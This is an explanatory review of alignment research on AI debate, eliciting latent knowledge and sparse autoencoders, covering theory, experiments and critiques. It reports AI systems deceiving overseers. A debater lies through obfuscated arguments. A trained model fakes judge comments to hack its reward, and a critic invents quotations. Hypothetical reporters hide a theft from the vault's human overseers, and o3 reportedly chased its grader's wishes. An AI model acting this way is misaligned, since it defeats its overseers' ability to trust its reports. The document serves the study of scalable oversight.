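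The proposal depends on the claim that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If so, a model that lies will tend to lose to a copy that tells the truth, and training will favor honesty. Irving and colleagues said only experiments could show whether the claim holds for a given kind of judge and question.

One of their examples, about counting prime numbers, shows how a single step can decide a long argument. In a small version, the judge asks how many primes there are from 1 to 16. The answer is six, but Alice says seven. The judge only has time to add small numbers and check whether one number is prime. Alice must divide her total between the two halves of the range, Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong, and they repeat this with that half.

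| Range in dispute | Alice's claims | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 4 primes in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 1 prime in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 1 prime in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5 and gives Bob the win. Alice could not abandon her lie in an earlier round, because her totals for the two halves always had to add up to a total she had already claimed. Four rounds are enough for sixteen numbers and about thirty for a billion, and the judge still checks only one number.

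Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to describe how far this could go. Suppose the judge is a fast procedure H that says yes or no. Alone, H can decide the questions in P. If one AI can supply evidence x, and the answer is yes whenever some x convinces H, the game covers NP. If a second AI can reply with y, Alice wins only if

there is an x such that, for every y, H(question, x, y) = yes.

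Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" and allows harder questions. If longer questions can have proportionately longer debates, the game can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem assumes the debaters play perfectly, no matter how much computation that requires. Irving and colleagues called the theorem an analogy and did not expect real systems to match it.

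### Six pixels

AI systems in 2018 could not hold a useful debate in words, so the first experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing one pixel at a time to the judge, a neural network that saw only those pixels. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and neither could misreport a pixel.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest wins if the liar can change the story | Honest wins if the liar must commit to one digit |
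|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column is a strict measure, because the researchers tried all nine false digits for each image and counted a loss if any of them won. Forcing the liar to commit in advance accounts for most of the gain with four pixels and about half with six. But the result is weak evidence about arguments in words, because a revealed pixel is always true and the debaters chose theirs by a search that had full access to the judge.

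### The early ratings

Irving and colleagues published ten reasons for worry alongside the proposal. People might believe whatever they want to hear, and no honest debater could then talk them out of a false belief. They might be unable to follow a dispute about one lemma in a proof thousands of pages long, and one debater might slip in a flaw that the other misses. Models trained for debate might be weaker than models trained in other ways. During training, both debaters might become honest, forget how to catch lies, and then start losing to a liar. The last worry was that "training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous." Irving and colleagues had no real answer, except that rewarding the two AIs for agreeing seemed worse, since both could then tell the same lie.

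Several of these worries are about people, and Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that researchers should study them without waiting for better AI, since people could play both debaters and the judge. They described debate as an amplifier that would help judges above some level of ability and mislead those below it, and said nobody knew whether people were above that level. In one informal trial, two experts debated a technical question in computer science, and the layperson judging them misunderstood the question and chose the liar. In a second debate, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who read the transcript identified the honest expert. Irving and Askell added that a negative result would be valuable because it would leave time to try something else. OpenAI backed the plan, and Irving and Askell's announcement on the company's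 website advertised full-time jobs for social scientists.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, compared debate with other proposals. For each, he asked whether it trains for the right goal, whether the model would adopt that goal, and how much training effort it would require and how much capability it would sacrifice. Debate did best on capability because of the complexity results, although he noted that no real model is arbitrarily strong. He called it "a very open question" whether honesty wins, since a complicated argument may be hard to defend even if it is true. The version he examined also let debaters inspect each other's internals for signs of deception. He noted that training them to do this might require deceptive models to practice on, which developers were trying not to create.

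### Obfuscated arguments

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported on debates about physics problems, with people playing every part. Dishonest debaters had found many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop most of them, but one trick still worked after every change. To keep debaters from changing what they meant by an ambiguous word, one new rule let an opponent question a copy of the debater saved at the time of the original statement.

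In the prime example, Bob won because he knew at each stage which half was wrong. If the range were instead far too large to count, and Bob had only an indirect test showing that the total was wrong, he would have to guess which half to dispute. A wrong guess would take the debate to a part where Alice's claims are true.

Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater gives a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. If one of 1,000 steps is false, checking 100 at random finds the error only one time in ten. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument of the same length, and the judge can hardly tell the two situations apart.

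Barnes and Christiano's simplest example concerns an enormous number that a quick test shows is not prime. A dishonest debater picks a size X and claims that the number has no prime factors below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent can't reliably tell which. If they could, they could keep narrowing the range until they found a factor, and finding factors of such numbers is extremely hard. Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would fool a careful judge, because it looks so unlike the honest argument. In physics, dishonest arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build a similar argument for every problem they had studied, by repeatedly adding claims that sounded reasonable and had about an even chance of being true.

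They concluded that they had been too hopeful because of the PSPACE result. If the debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust roughly those conclusions for which the debaters could write out the whole argument to be checked. Many good judgments do not meet that standard. A physicist may be rightly 90% confident in a claim because of long experience, yet have no argument that a layperson could check step by step.

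It is hard to say how well anyone foresaw this problem. Barnes and Christiano credited Irving and others with pointing out, years earlier, that the best play might take too much computation. The document they linked to is private, so outsiders cannot see how specific the warning was. The 2018 list of worries included imperfect play and hidden flaws, but as separate points. Hubinger came close earlier in 2020 when he worried that complicated true arguments would be hard to defend, though the difficulty found in the experiments was in attacking complicated false ones. Nobody seems to have predicted that ordinary people could produce such false arguments so readily. Irving and Askell deserve credit because the kind of experiment they had asked for exposed the problem within two years.

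### Two repairs

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) changed the rules so that the honest side needs only a manageable number of steps, even against a liar who can take exponentially more. Its protocols also cover AI systems that behave partly at random, a case the 2018 paper had left unsolved. That case is hard because, in a long simulation, a liar could choose the supposedly random events so that each looks plausible but the outcome is extremely unlikely.

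This repair assumes that the honest debater can produce a complete argument that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that the debater may be unable to, because a computation that is short for an AI can become too long to write out once every step is simple enough for a human. The debaters can avoid writing everything out by breaking the problem into parts and debating only one of them, but this brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

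*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changed the second debater's task. The prover breaks the question into smaller claims, and the estimator gives a probability for each instead of having to find the false one. If one of 1,000 claims is false, the estimator can rate each claim 99.9% likely to be true. If nobody can tell the claims apart, the prover cannot find one whose rating is badly wrong. Those ratings imply one expected error, so the judge has no reason to accept the conclusion.

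The protocol can also put honest provers at a disadvantage. A true argument that collapses if any of its 1,000 steps is false could receive the same 99.9% ratings, each wrong by only a tenth of a percentage point, and the judge would doubt it too. The protocol therefore assumes that the honest side has an argument that can tolerate small errors in the estimates. One reader admired the mathematics but found the title somewhat misleading and did not think the work should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem. Another replied that most people who knew about the problem should change their views a lot, because the remaining risk was of failing to establish true answers. That failure is safer than accepting false answers, but developers will not use a method that fails this way too often.

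### What judges did

While theorists worked on the rules of debate, other researchers tested whether it helps human judges. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), hired writers argued for a right and a wrong answer to questions about stories of around 5,000 words. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with each story. They did better when they saw quotes the writers had picked out, but adding the writers' arguments didn't help them further. The researchers suspected that the two sides needed to answer each other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added counterarguments, kept the better half of a pool of 32 judges and gave them five minutes, but the arguments still did not help.

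*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a different result with similar questions. Its 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team. The judges could not see any of the story, but they could ask questions and decide when to stop. The debaters could reveal short quotes, which the software marked as genuine. The study compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge talks to a single adviser who defends the wrong answer half the time. Judges were more accurate with debate, and the conversations were about a third shorter. But when GPT-4 played the experts, debate was no better than consultancy.

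Language models soon became better debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had stronger models debate texts that weaker judges could not see. Debate helped the judges, and it helped them more when the researchers optimized the debaters to be persuasive. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model on debates against itself. But Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debates without a hidden text did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

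The largest recent study with human judges is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Across five experiments, 507 people judged debates by Claude Opus 4.5 on claims about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. By design, about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic.

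| Experiment | Judge | Compared with | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | People with limited time to read the story | Story and quotes, no arguments | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues | People who could not see the story | One adviser | 74% | 84% |
| Arnesen and colleagues, hard questions | Language model | One adviser | 56.7% | 65.7% |
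| Carro and colleagues | People | Their own earlier answers | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Its own earlier answers | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Its own earlier answers | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing debate with different alternatives. It is easier for debate to beat an adviser who lies half the time than a judge who already has the relevant quotes. Arnesen and colleagues also tested judges who heard one adviser for each side, but the advisers didn't respond to each other. Those judges scored 62.0% on the hard questions, so more than half of debate's nine-point gain over a single adviser came just from hearing both sides. On easy questions, the exchange between the debaters added almost nothing.

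The results also depend on how much the judge knows compared with the debaters. Judges who cannot see the story know almost nothing at first, so any quote helps. Debaters have less to offer a judge who could have answered the question alone, and they may confuse that judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at recognizing right answers. This may explain why people gained in the work by Carro and colleagues while AI judges that already scored around 85% had mixed results. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 was not statistically significant. The people improved by 16 points, but only to 57.6%, which is a poor score on questions with two choices.

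Experiments that hide a text from the judge use the debaters' extra knowledge as a stand-in for superior intelligence. Irving and colleagues suggested this in 2018, as a way of replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". Extra knowledge is probably the easier case, because a genuine quote can settle an argument about a story, while an AI that reaches a conclusion through better judgment may have nothing comparable to show. The strongest positive results come from these experiments, so they may overstate how much debate would help people supervise a more intelligent system.

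### Training a model with debate

Most of these experiments tested debate as a way to inform judges, but it was originally proposed as a training method. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes using it to train a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash at Google DeepMind. The model played both Alice, who solved competition-style mathematics problems, and Bob, who criticized her solutions. A weaker model, which stayed fixed during training, judged whether Alice's answers were right. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

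When Alice trained without Bob, she soon learned to fool the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions included comments written as if they came from the judge. Her rewards rose while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge remained reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy held up. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7% with Bob, 72.6% without him, and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. The peak was only slightly higher with Bob than without him, but the stability is valuable because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

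The game worked only with limits on Bob. In early runs he impressed the judge by writing at great length and won nearly every time, so the researchers limited him to 150 words. They think debate training will probably teach players to fool the judge unless something restrains them. When they weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations and bluffed, though letting Alice reply undid much of the damage. Another group trained a different model on easier mathematics and found that debate raised accuracy but that the critic learned to exploit the judge.

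Bob's incentives also differ from those in the 2018 proposal, where both debaters could defend the same answer. The proposal gave this as a reason for optimism, since neither debater would have to lie. In this experiment, Bob earned more whenever the judge rejected Alice's solution, even if it was correct. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training he rarely conceded. The experiment therefore supports the broad idea of training against a critic better than it supports the claim that both players will become honest.

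### The four tests

The theorems and the main experimental results, including the negative ones, have held up. "AI Safety via Debate" (2018) did not claim to show that debate would work with people, and later evidence suggests that it sometimes does.

"AI Safety via Debate" predicted that judges would have biases that debaters could exploit, and Kenton and colleagues saw this happen. It also suggested using several judges and giving more weight to the better ones. Carro and colleagues got their best human result from a weighted vote, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. The evidence for the worry about training AI to be convincing is more mixed. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, more persuasive debaters led judges to the truth more often, whereas Bob's persuasion often had little to do with the truth.

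Researchers' opinions of debate have moved in both directions, often among the same people. Christiano helped propose debate and later helped report its most serious theoretical flaw. Kenton's group reported mixed results in 2024 and two years later called its findings a "positive update". A rating of debate from 2018, 2021 or 2024 would have depended heavily on the newest results at the time.

Researchers have used the work widely. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman, whose group ran the New York experiments, described debate between AIs with a human moderator as the group's main agenda for this problem. The Australian AI Safety Institute collaborated on *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026). *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might use debate in a safety case, a structured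 argument that a system is safe enough to use. However, none of these papers reports that a developer used debate to train a released model, so Ngo's complaint that the step from RLHF to scalable oversight never came still seems partly justified.

Whether debate makes very capable AI safer depends on how well it works as the gap between debater and judge widens. Elasky and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of four games in which weaker systems oversaw stronger ones. For a given gap in ability, debate had the highest success rate, but success fell in all four games as the stronger side improved. Longer debates may recover some of the loss, as they did for Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge. But that judge was checking mathematics, where every answer is right or wrong. The researchers expect persuasive nonsense to be harder to detect in questions about values or open-ended research.

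## Eliciting latent knowledge

A judge in a debate hears about a flaw only if one of the debaters can find and explain it. After leaving OpenAI, Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit doing theoretical work on alignment. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), ARC's first technical report, examined what would still go wrong if debate and similar methods worked as well as anyone hoped. An AI might still learn things that people could not learn in time, even with AI assistants teaching them. The paper gave the name ELK to the problem of getting an AI to report such knowledge.

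### Two reporters

In the report's main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video looks best to people. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they can judge only the video. If a sequence lets a thief put up a screen showing a picture of the diamond, the predicted video will look perfect.

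The predictor must in some sense represent the screen, or it could not predict the picture. Christiano and colleagues want to add a "reporter", an extra output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" The obvious way to train it is on cases where people are sure of the answer, in the hope that its answers stay honest in harder cases.

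Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. The "direct translator" translates what the predictor has computed about the diamond into human terms. The "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
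| A clumsy thief takes it | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a fake picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can label the first two cases but not the third, which is where they need the reporter. If they mislabel some training cases, the human simulator does better than the direct translator because it copies their mistakes. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues did not want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than the vault's AI could find ways around them.

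### A strategy and its counterexample

ARC studied the problem as a game. A "builder" proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker" describes a way the predictor might work that would make the strategy produce a dishonest reporter. The breaker's scenario must be plausible but need not be likely, because ARC wanted a method that works however training shapes the AI's internal workings. ARC feared that methods tested on weaker systems would fail soon after AI surpassed people, leaving little time to replace them.

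One strategy uses the order in which the predictor computes events. Suppose it simulates a night in the vault hour by hour. A thief takes the diamond behind a screen at one o'clock, and at five the screen tears in view of the camera. The direct translator can answer once the simulation reaches one o'clock, but the human simulator can't answer until it reaches five, because its answer depends on everything a person will see. The builder therefore penalizes a reporter for using results that the predictor computes late. The builder also penalizes the reporter's own computation, to keep it from redoing the predictor's work.

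The breaker responds with a more careful thief, who rigs the camera at one o'clock to show the diamond whatever happens, then takes the diamond at three if nobody will be able to tell. At one o'clock, the predictor cannot yet determine whether the diamond will disappear, but it can already predict that people will believe it is safe. A dishonest reporter can answer "yes" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. If that shortcut ever saves time during training, the penalty favors the reporter that hides the theft.

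Other strategies tried to improve the labels. For example, a trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool a second person who watches the video, and then label what happened. This rules out a reporter that imitates the watcher, but not one that imitates a person who checks for every trick humans know. Such a reporter would still miss a trick based on physics that no human understands. The report arrives at a problem it calls ontology mismatch, in which the AI's concepts may not match ours. A predictor that models the world only as particles may have no single place where it stores "the diamond".

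### The center's hopes and the prize contest

In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) introduced eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) as an open problem central to alignment. Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress toward either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard. That forecast is difficult to get wrong because either outcome counts as success, so Christiano's own numbers are more useful. He gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would qualitatively change ARC's picture.

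Karnofsky's *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* encouraged others to work on the problem. He considered it an important piece of alignment, given how young the field was, and thought newcomers could contribute because they only had to make one move in the game at a time. He was on ARC's board, so his judgment was not independent.

The contest, described in Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ran in early 2022 and offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a strategy that handled every counterexample the center had described so far. A proposal could win without solving the problem, as long as defeating it required a new counterexample. The center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that 25 people submitted 30 proposals in the first round, and eight of them shared $70,000. Its *ELK prize results* lists a final count of 197 proposals, 32 prizes and 24 honorable mentions,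 with $274,000 awarded in total and no prize larger than $20,000.

Sam Marks won with a proposal to train reporters for continuity by penalizing answers that jump when the predictor's internal state changes only slightly. For example, in a series of thefts, the thief might put up the fake picture faster each time, in one second, then half a second, then a quarter. By the tenth theft, it goes up between two frames of the video. Hardly anything has changed in the vault since the ninth theft, so the direct translator's answers barely change, but the human simulator abruptly switches from "stolen" to "safe". However, the predictor might store its knowledge as something like sentences, where inserting the word "not" is a small change with a large effect on the meaning. An honest reporter's answers would then have to jump too.

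The most common winning idea was to reward the reporter if its answers helped a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. ARC's counterexample was that the reporter could send the second AI hidden messages by making up details nobody can check, such as events on the far side of the moon.

ARC published a counterexample for every family of prizewinning proposals. It was therefore judging proposals on their novelty relative to the counterexamples it had already listed, and a prize did not mean that ARC thought the strategy worked. Karnofsky's entries would have earned $15,000 if he had been eligible. He estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours on the contest, and said he had no solution that excited him as substantive progress on alignment.

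ARC was surprised by the quality of the contest entries, but found that most explored approaches it had already considered. ARC may have already identified most of the plausible approaches, or its long report may have led entrants to the same ones.

### Was it the right problem?

Several researchers doubted that it was. In July 2022, Soares argued in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* that work on ELK assumed away the main danger. He expected a "sharp left turn", in which an AI quickly becomes capable in many new areas but its good behavior fails to carry over. Its new abilities might not come from gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains a network, just as most human technology comes from culture and not from genes. A reporter trained alongside the AI could then lose its ability to interpret it. A reporter that could still interpret the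 AI would itself be a very capable system, and people would need a way to keep it honest. Soares warned that he was probably misunderstanding some of the plans he criticized.

Christiano found this too vague to use. He asked for a specific way an AI might think that would defeat the approach, and said he saw no big dealbreakers when he worked through examples. Wentworth objected that stating the difficulty concretely may be the hardest part of the work, so a method that handles only concrete difficulties could miss the most important ones. Christiano answered that he wanted examples, not formal definitions, and that any real pattern of failure should show up in particular cases.

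Christiano's rule seems a good way to decide what to work on next, since researchers cannot fix a problem they cannot describe. It gives less reason for confidence that a strategy works, because a strategy with no known counterexamples could still fail for some ways an AI might think.

Some readers focused on ELK's assumptions. *Core assumptions of ELK* argued that the problem is unsolvable unless the AI's concepts overlap with human ones, because otherwise there may be no natural difference between an honest reporter and a human simulator. *What does the natural abstraction framework say about ELK* was more hopeful about this overlap and treated ELK as one of the main uses for natural abstractions, the theory that different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts. *ELK shaving*, a May 2022 post, was the harshest. It called the problem a very narrow "philosophical rabbit hole" and asked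 how trusting the reporter differs from trusting the AI. It also quoted Yudkowsky's remark that Christiano's complicated schemes had no chance of working before DeepMind destroyed the world.

Other researchers thought the worst-case standard was stricter than necessary. Christiano and colleagues described two common reasons such researchers were optimistic: training on easy questions might be enough to produce honest answers to hard ones, or people might be able to rely on weaker AI until it could help them solve alignment. They did not claim to have refuted either view, but they wanted a plan that did not depend on either.

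### Contrast-consistent search

A year after the ELK report, Burns, Ye and colleagues studied a similar problem through experiments on existing models in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks in a model's activations for a record of what is true, without using the model's answers or human labels.

The researchers take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and give the model two versions, one with the answer "Yes" and one with "No". A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, assigns each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". To keep the probe from just detecting the last word, they first subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". They then train the probe to minimize

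(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small if the probe gives either one a probability near 0.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

This divides the statements into two groups but does not show which group contains the true ones. Burns and colleagues calculated their scores using whichever assignment of "true" and "false" to the groups gave the higher accuracy.

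"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that looks for answers in a model's activations without being trained on correct answers. The tests covered six models and ten sets of questions about topics such as movie reviews, news and common sense. Excluding one model that had trained on most of the questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias toward one answer. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%, so CCS recovered only part of what the activations contained.

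The test closest to ELK used prompts that began with wrongly answered questions, to induce the model to give more wrong answers. This failed on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS applied to the same model stayed accurate, at 83.8%. The gap suggests that the model had knowledge its answers didn't reflect, but Burns and colleagues noted that the models behaved similarly when the earlier questions had correct answers, so the unusual prompt may have caused the drop without any tendency to imitate mistakes. They also said they had not tested CCS on models that actively lie.

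They argued that few features of a model other than truth would satisfy these consistency conditions. Farquhar and colleagues challenged this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), which found that CCS can pick out other features. Suppose a model's activations record both the truth and what most people believe, and the question is whether humans use only a tenth of their brains. If most people think so, a probe for popular belief gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0, while a probe for truth gives p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1. Both get a perfect score of zero, so the formula does not favor the direct translator over the human simulator.

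CCS tends to find whatever feature most strongly distinguishes the two statements in each pair once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to remove distracting features by grouping similar examples and adjusting each group separately. This can help with irrelevant features of the text, but it doesn't distinguish what a model knows from what it knows somebody else believes.

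In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models on 12 sets of questions to make systematic errors if and only if the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes on the middle layers usually found the correct answer even when the model answered incorrectly. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it.

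These results are better than those for CCS, and the test is closer to the original problem because the model demonstrably has the right answer but gives a different one. However, the best probe learned from labeled examples, so the test measures how well honesty carries over from easy questions to somewhat harder ones. The researchers knew the probe worked because they could also label the harder questions, which nobody could do in the vault scenario.

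### Heuristic arguments

ARC kept looking for a theoretical solution. By mid-2022, Christiano described its daily work as writing algorithms to solve ELK with "heuristic arguments" and looking for cases where they fail. ARC later released a paper on formalizing the presumption of independence, which it called an open problem central to its approach to ELK.

A heuristic argument resembles a proof but gives a best guess that later arguments can overturn. Suppose an alarm sounds only if two sensors both trigger, and each triggers on one night in ten. With no other information, it is reasonable to presume the sensors are independent and expect an alarm on one night in a hundred. If someone then points out that both run on the same faulty battery, the estimate should rise, perhaps to nearly one in ten. Mathematicians often reason like this, but nobody has a general set of rules for it.

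Such rules could help with ELK by explaining a predictor's behavior. On ordinary nights, the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera because the diamond is there. If people had a good enough explanation of those forecasts, they could check whether it also covers a new case. If the predictor forecasts the same picture for a different reason, such as a screen in front of the lens, they could reject the plan without understanding the trick. This avoids translating all the AI's concepts, but it requires a way to find explanations for enormous networks and to decide when a reason counts as different.

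In a 2023 survey of alignment research, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, called Christiano the most respected alignment researcher in most circles but dismissed the new work as "galaxy-brained math proofs". His main reason was that nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments and intuition, with little help from sophisticated theory. He also rated the other major agendas and thought none was on track.

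| Agenda | Aschenbrenner's rating in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Heuristic arguments | Really skeptical |
| Reverse-engineering neural networks | May yield insights, but probably too slow if very capable AI is near |
| RLHF | Works well now, but probably won't scale to superhuman models |
| Scalable oversight, then AI that helps with alignment research | Closest to a plausible plan, but unambitious and may well fail |
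| MIRI's abstract theory | Really skeptical |

Aschenbrenner praised CCS. He liked its style even more than its result, because the researchers had looked for a method that might work on superhuman models and then tested it on current ones. He was not a detached judge, since he also thanked Burns for years of discussion and for help with the essay. Farquhar and colleagues published their critique later that year. It counts against the result, but it also supports Aschenbrenner's view of experimental work, because other researchers found the flaw within about a year.

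### Secrets with known answers

More recent experiments give models specific information to hide. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to play a version of the game Taboo, in which it describes a secret word without saying it. The word never appeared in the training data or the prompt, so the model had to infer it. The researchers tried to uncover the word by questioning the model and by examining its internals.

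This is a useful test of whether a tool can find a hidden fact, but it is much easier than ELK because the researchers chose the word and can recognize a correct answer, and because an ordinary word is already a human concept. Lie detection differs from ELK in another way, since a lie detector looks for a conflict between what a model says and what it believes, and can succeed without revealing the truth. In ELK, the people guarding the vault need to know where the diamond is, even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone and has simply learned to say what people would conclude.

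In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formally define the original problem. They represent the world as variables linked by cause and effect, some of which the developers cannot observe. An answer is honest if it gives the value the AI considers most probable, and truthful if it gives the actual value. The AI earns a reward when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess.

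Suppose the evaluator grades 1,000 answers. If 20 of the grades are wrong in a way the AI can learn to predict, an honest AI that knows all the answers scores 980, while one that imitates the evaluator scores 1,000. Friedl and colleagues prove that in such cases every AI that performs optimally imitates the evaluator. If all 1,000 grades are right, both AIs get a perfect score. If nothing else in training favors one over the other, training may then produce the imitator, which will answer wrongly wherever the evaluator would.

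Friedl and colleagues prove that feedback on an AI's behavior cannot guarantee honesty, a weaker result than their title suggests. ELK may still be possible, because developers could use evidence from inside the model or find a training method that favors honest reporters for some other reason. Christiano and colleagues had reached the same conclusion informally in 2021, which is why they tried penalties based on how a reporter computes its answers. The proof also assumes that people and the AI describe the world with the same variables, so it does not cover ontology mismatch. The paper does connect the vault example to current training, since OpenAI's o3 increasingly followed what it believed its grader wanted, much as the imitator does.

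### Scoring the problem and the solutions

The problem has held up much better than the proposed solutions. Nobody has refuted the argument that an honest reporter and a human simulator can be indistinguishable in training, and there is now a proof of one version of it. The accuracy figures for CCS also stand, but the claim that consistency identifies truth has not held up.

Christiano and colleagues foresaw this weakness a year before Burns and colleagues published. One strategy in their 2021 report was to penalize reporters for giving inconsistent answers. But they suspected that a dishonest reporter could always give consistent answers, since otherwise consistency checks alone would be enough to establish the truth. This is specific enough to count as a successful prediction, although they left open whether a better consistency check might work. Soares's warning about sudden gains in capability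 remains untested.

People have used the problem widely. It was a main topic among alignment researchers in early 2022, with weekend retreats devoted to it, and many junior researchers first tried theoretical work through the contest. The research group EleutherAI took it up as a project in its own *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, and the experiments with Bob and the secret word were both aimed at it. Researchers have used the solutions less. Many experiments use linear probes, but probes existed long before ELK.

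None of this yet makes very capable AI safer in the way ARC intended. Friedl and colleagues offer no solution, and researchers have tested the best-performing methods only where they already know the answers. ARC's move to heuristic arguments suggests that it learned something about the obstacle in 2022, which may satisfy the looser of its two forecasts. Christiano's 50% estimate remains unresolved, because the lack of a worst-case solution after several years is not proof that none exists. Funding this work has produced a clear statement of a hard problem for a modest price, but not yet a working reporter.

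## Sparse autoencoders

A linear probe finds a concept in a model's activations only if researchers already have the concept in mind and can label examples of it. People searching for an AI's hidden goals may not be able to do either. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a long list of features from the activations without labels, and researchers then work out what each feature means. By 2024, SAEs were the most popular topic in interpretability. In 2025, one of the main teams developing SAEs cut back its work on them after simple probes outperformed them on a practical task.

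### More concepts than neurons

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern of activity across them. The patterns overlap, but this causes little confusion if only a few concepts are present at a time.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and three concepts to represent. Text about bridges activates the first neuron, French text activates the second, and computer code activates both in a ratio of 3 to 4. An SAE for this layer has three features. Its first half, the encoder, calculates the strength of each feature from the neurons' values, n₁ and n₂:

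bridge = max(0, n₁ − n₂)

French = max(0, n₂ − 2n₁)

code = max(0, 2n₁ + 2n₂ − 9)

| Text | Neurons (n₁, n₂) | Bridge | French | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a bridge | (4, 0) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| In French | (0, 4) | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Computer code | (3, 4) | 0 | 0 | 5 |

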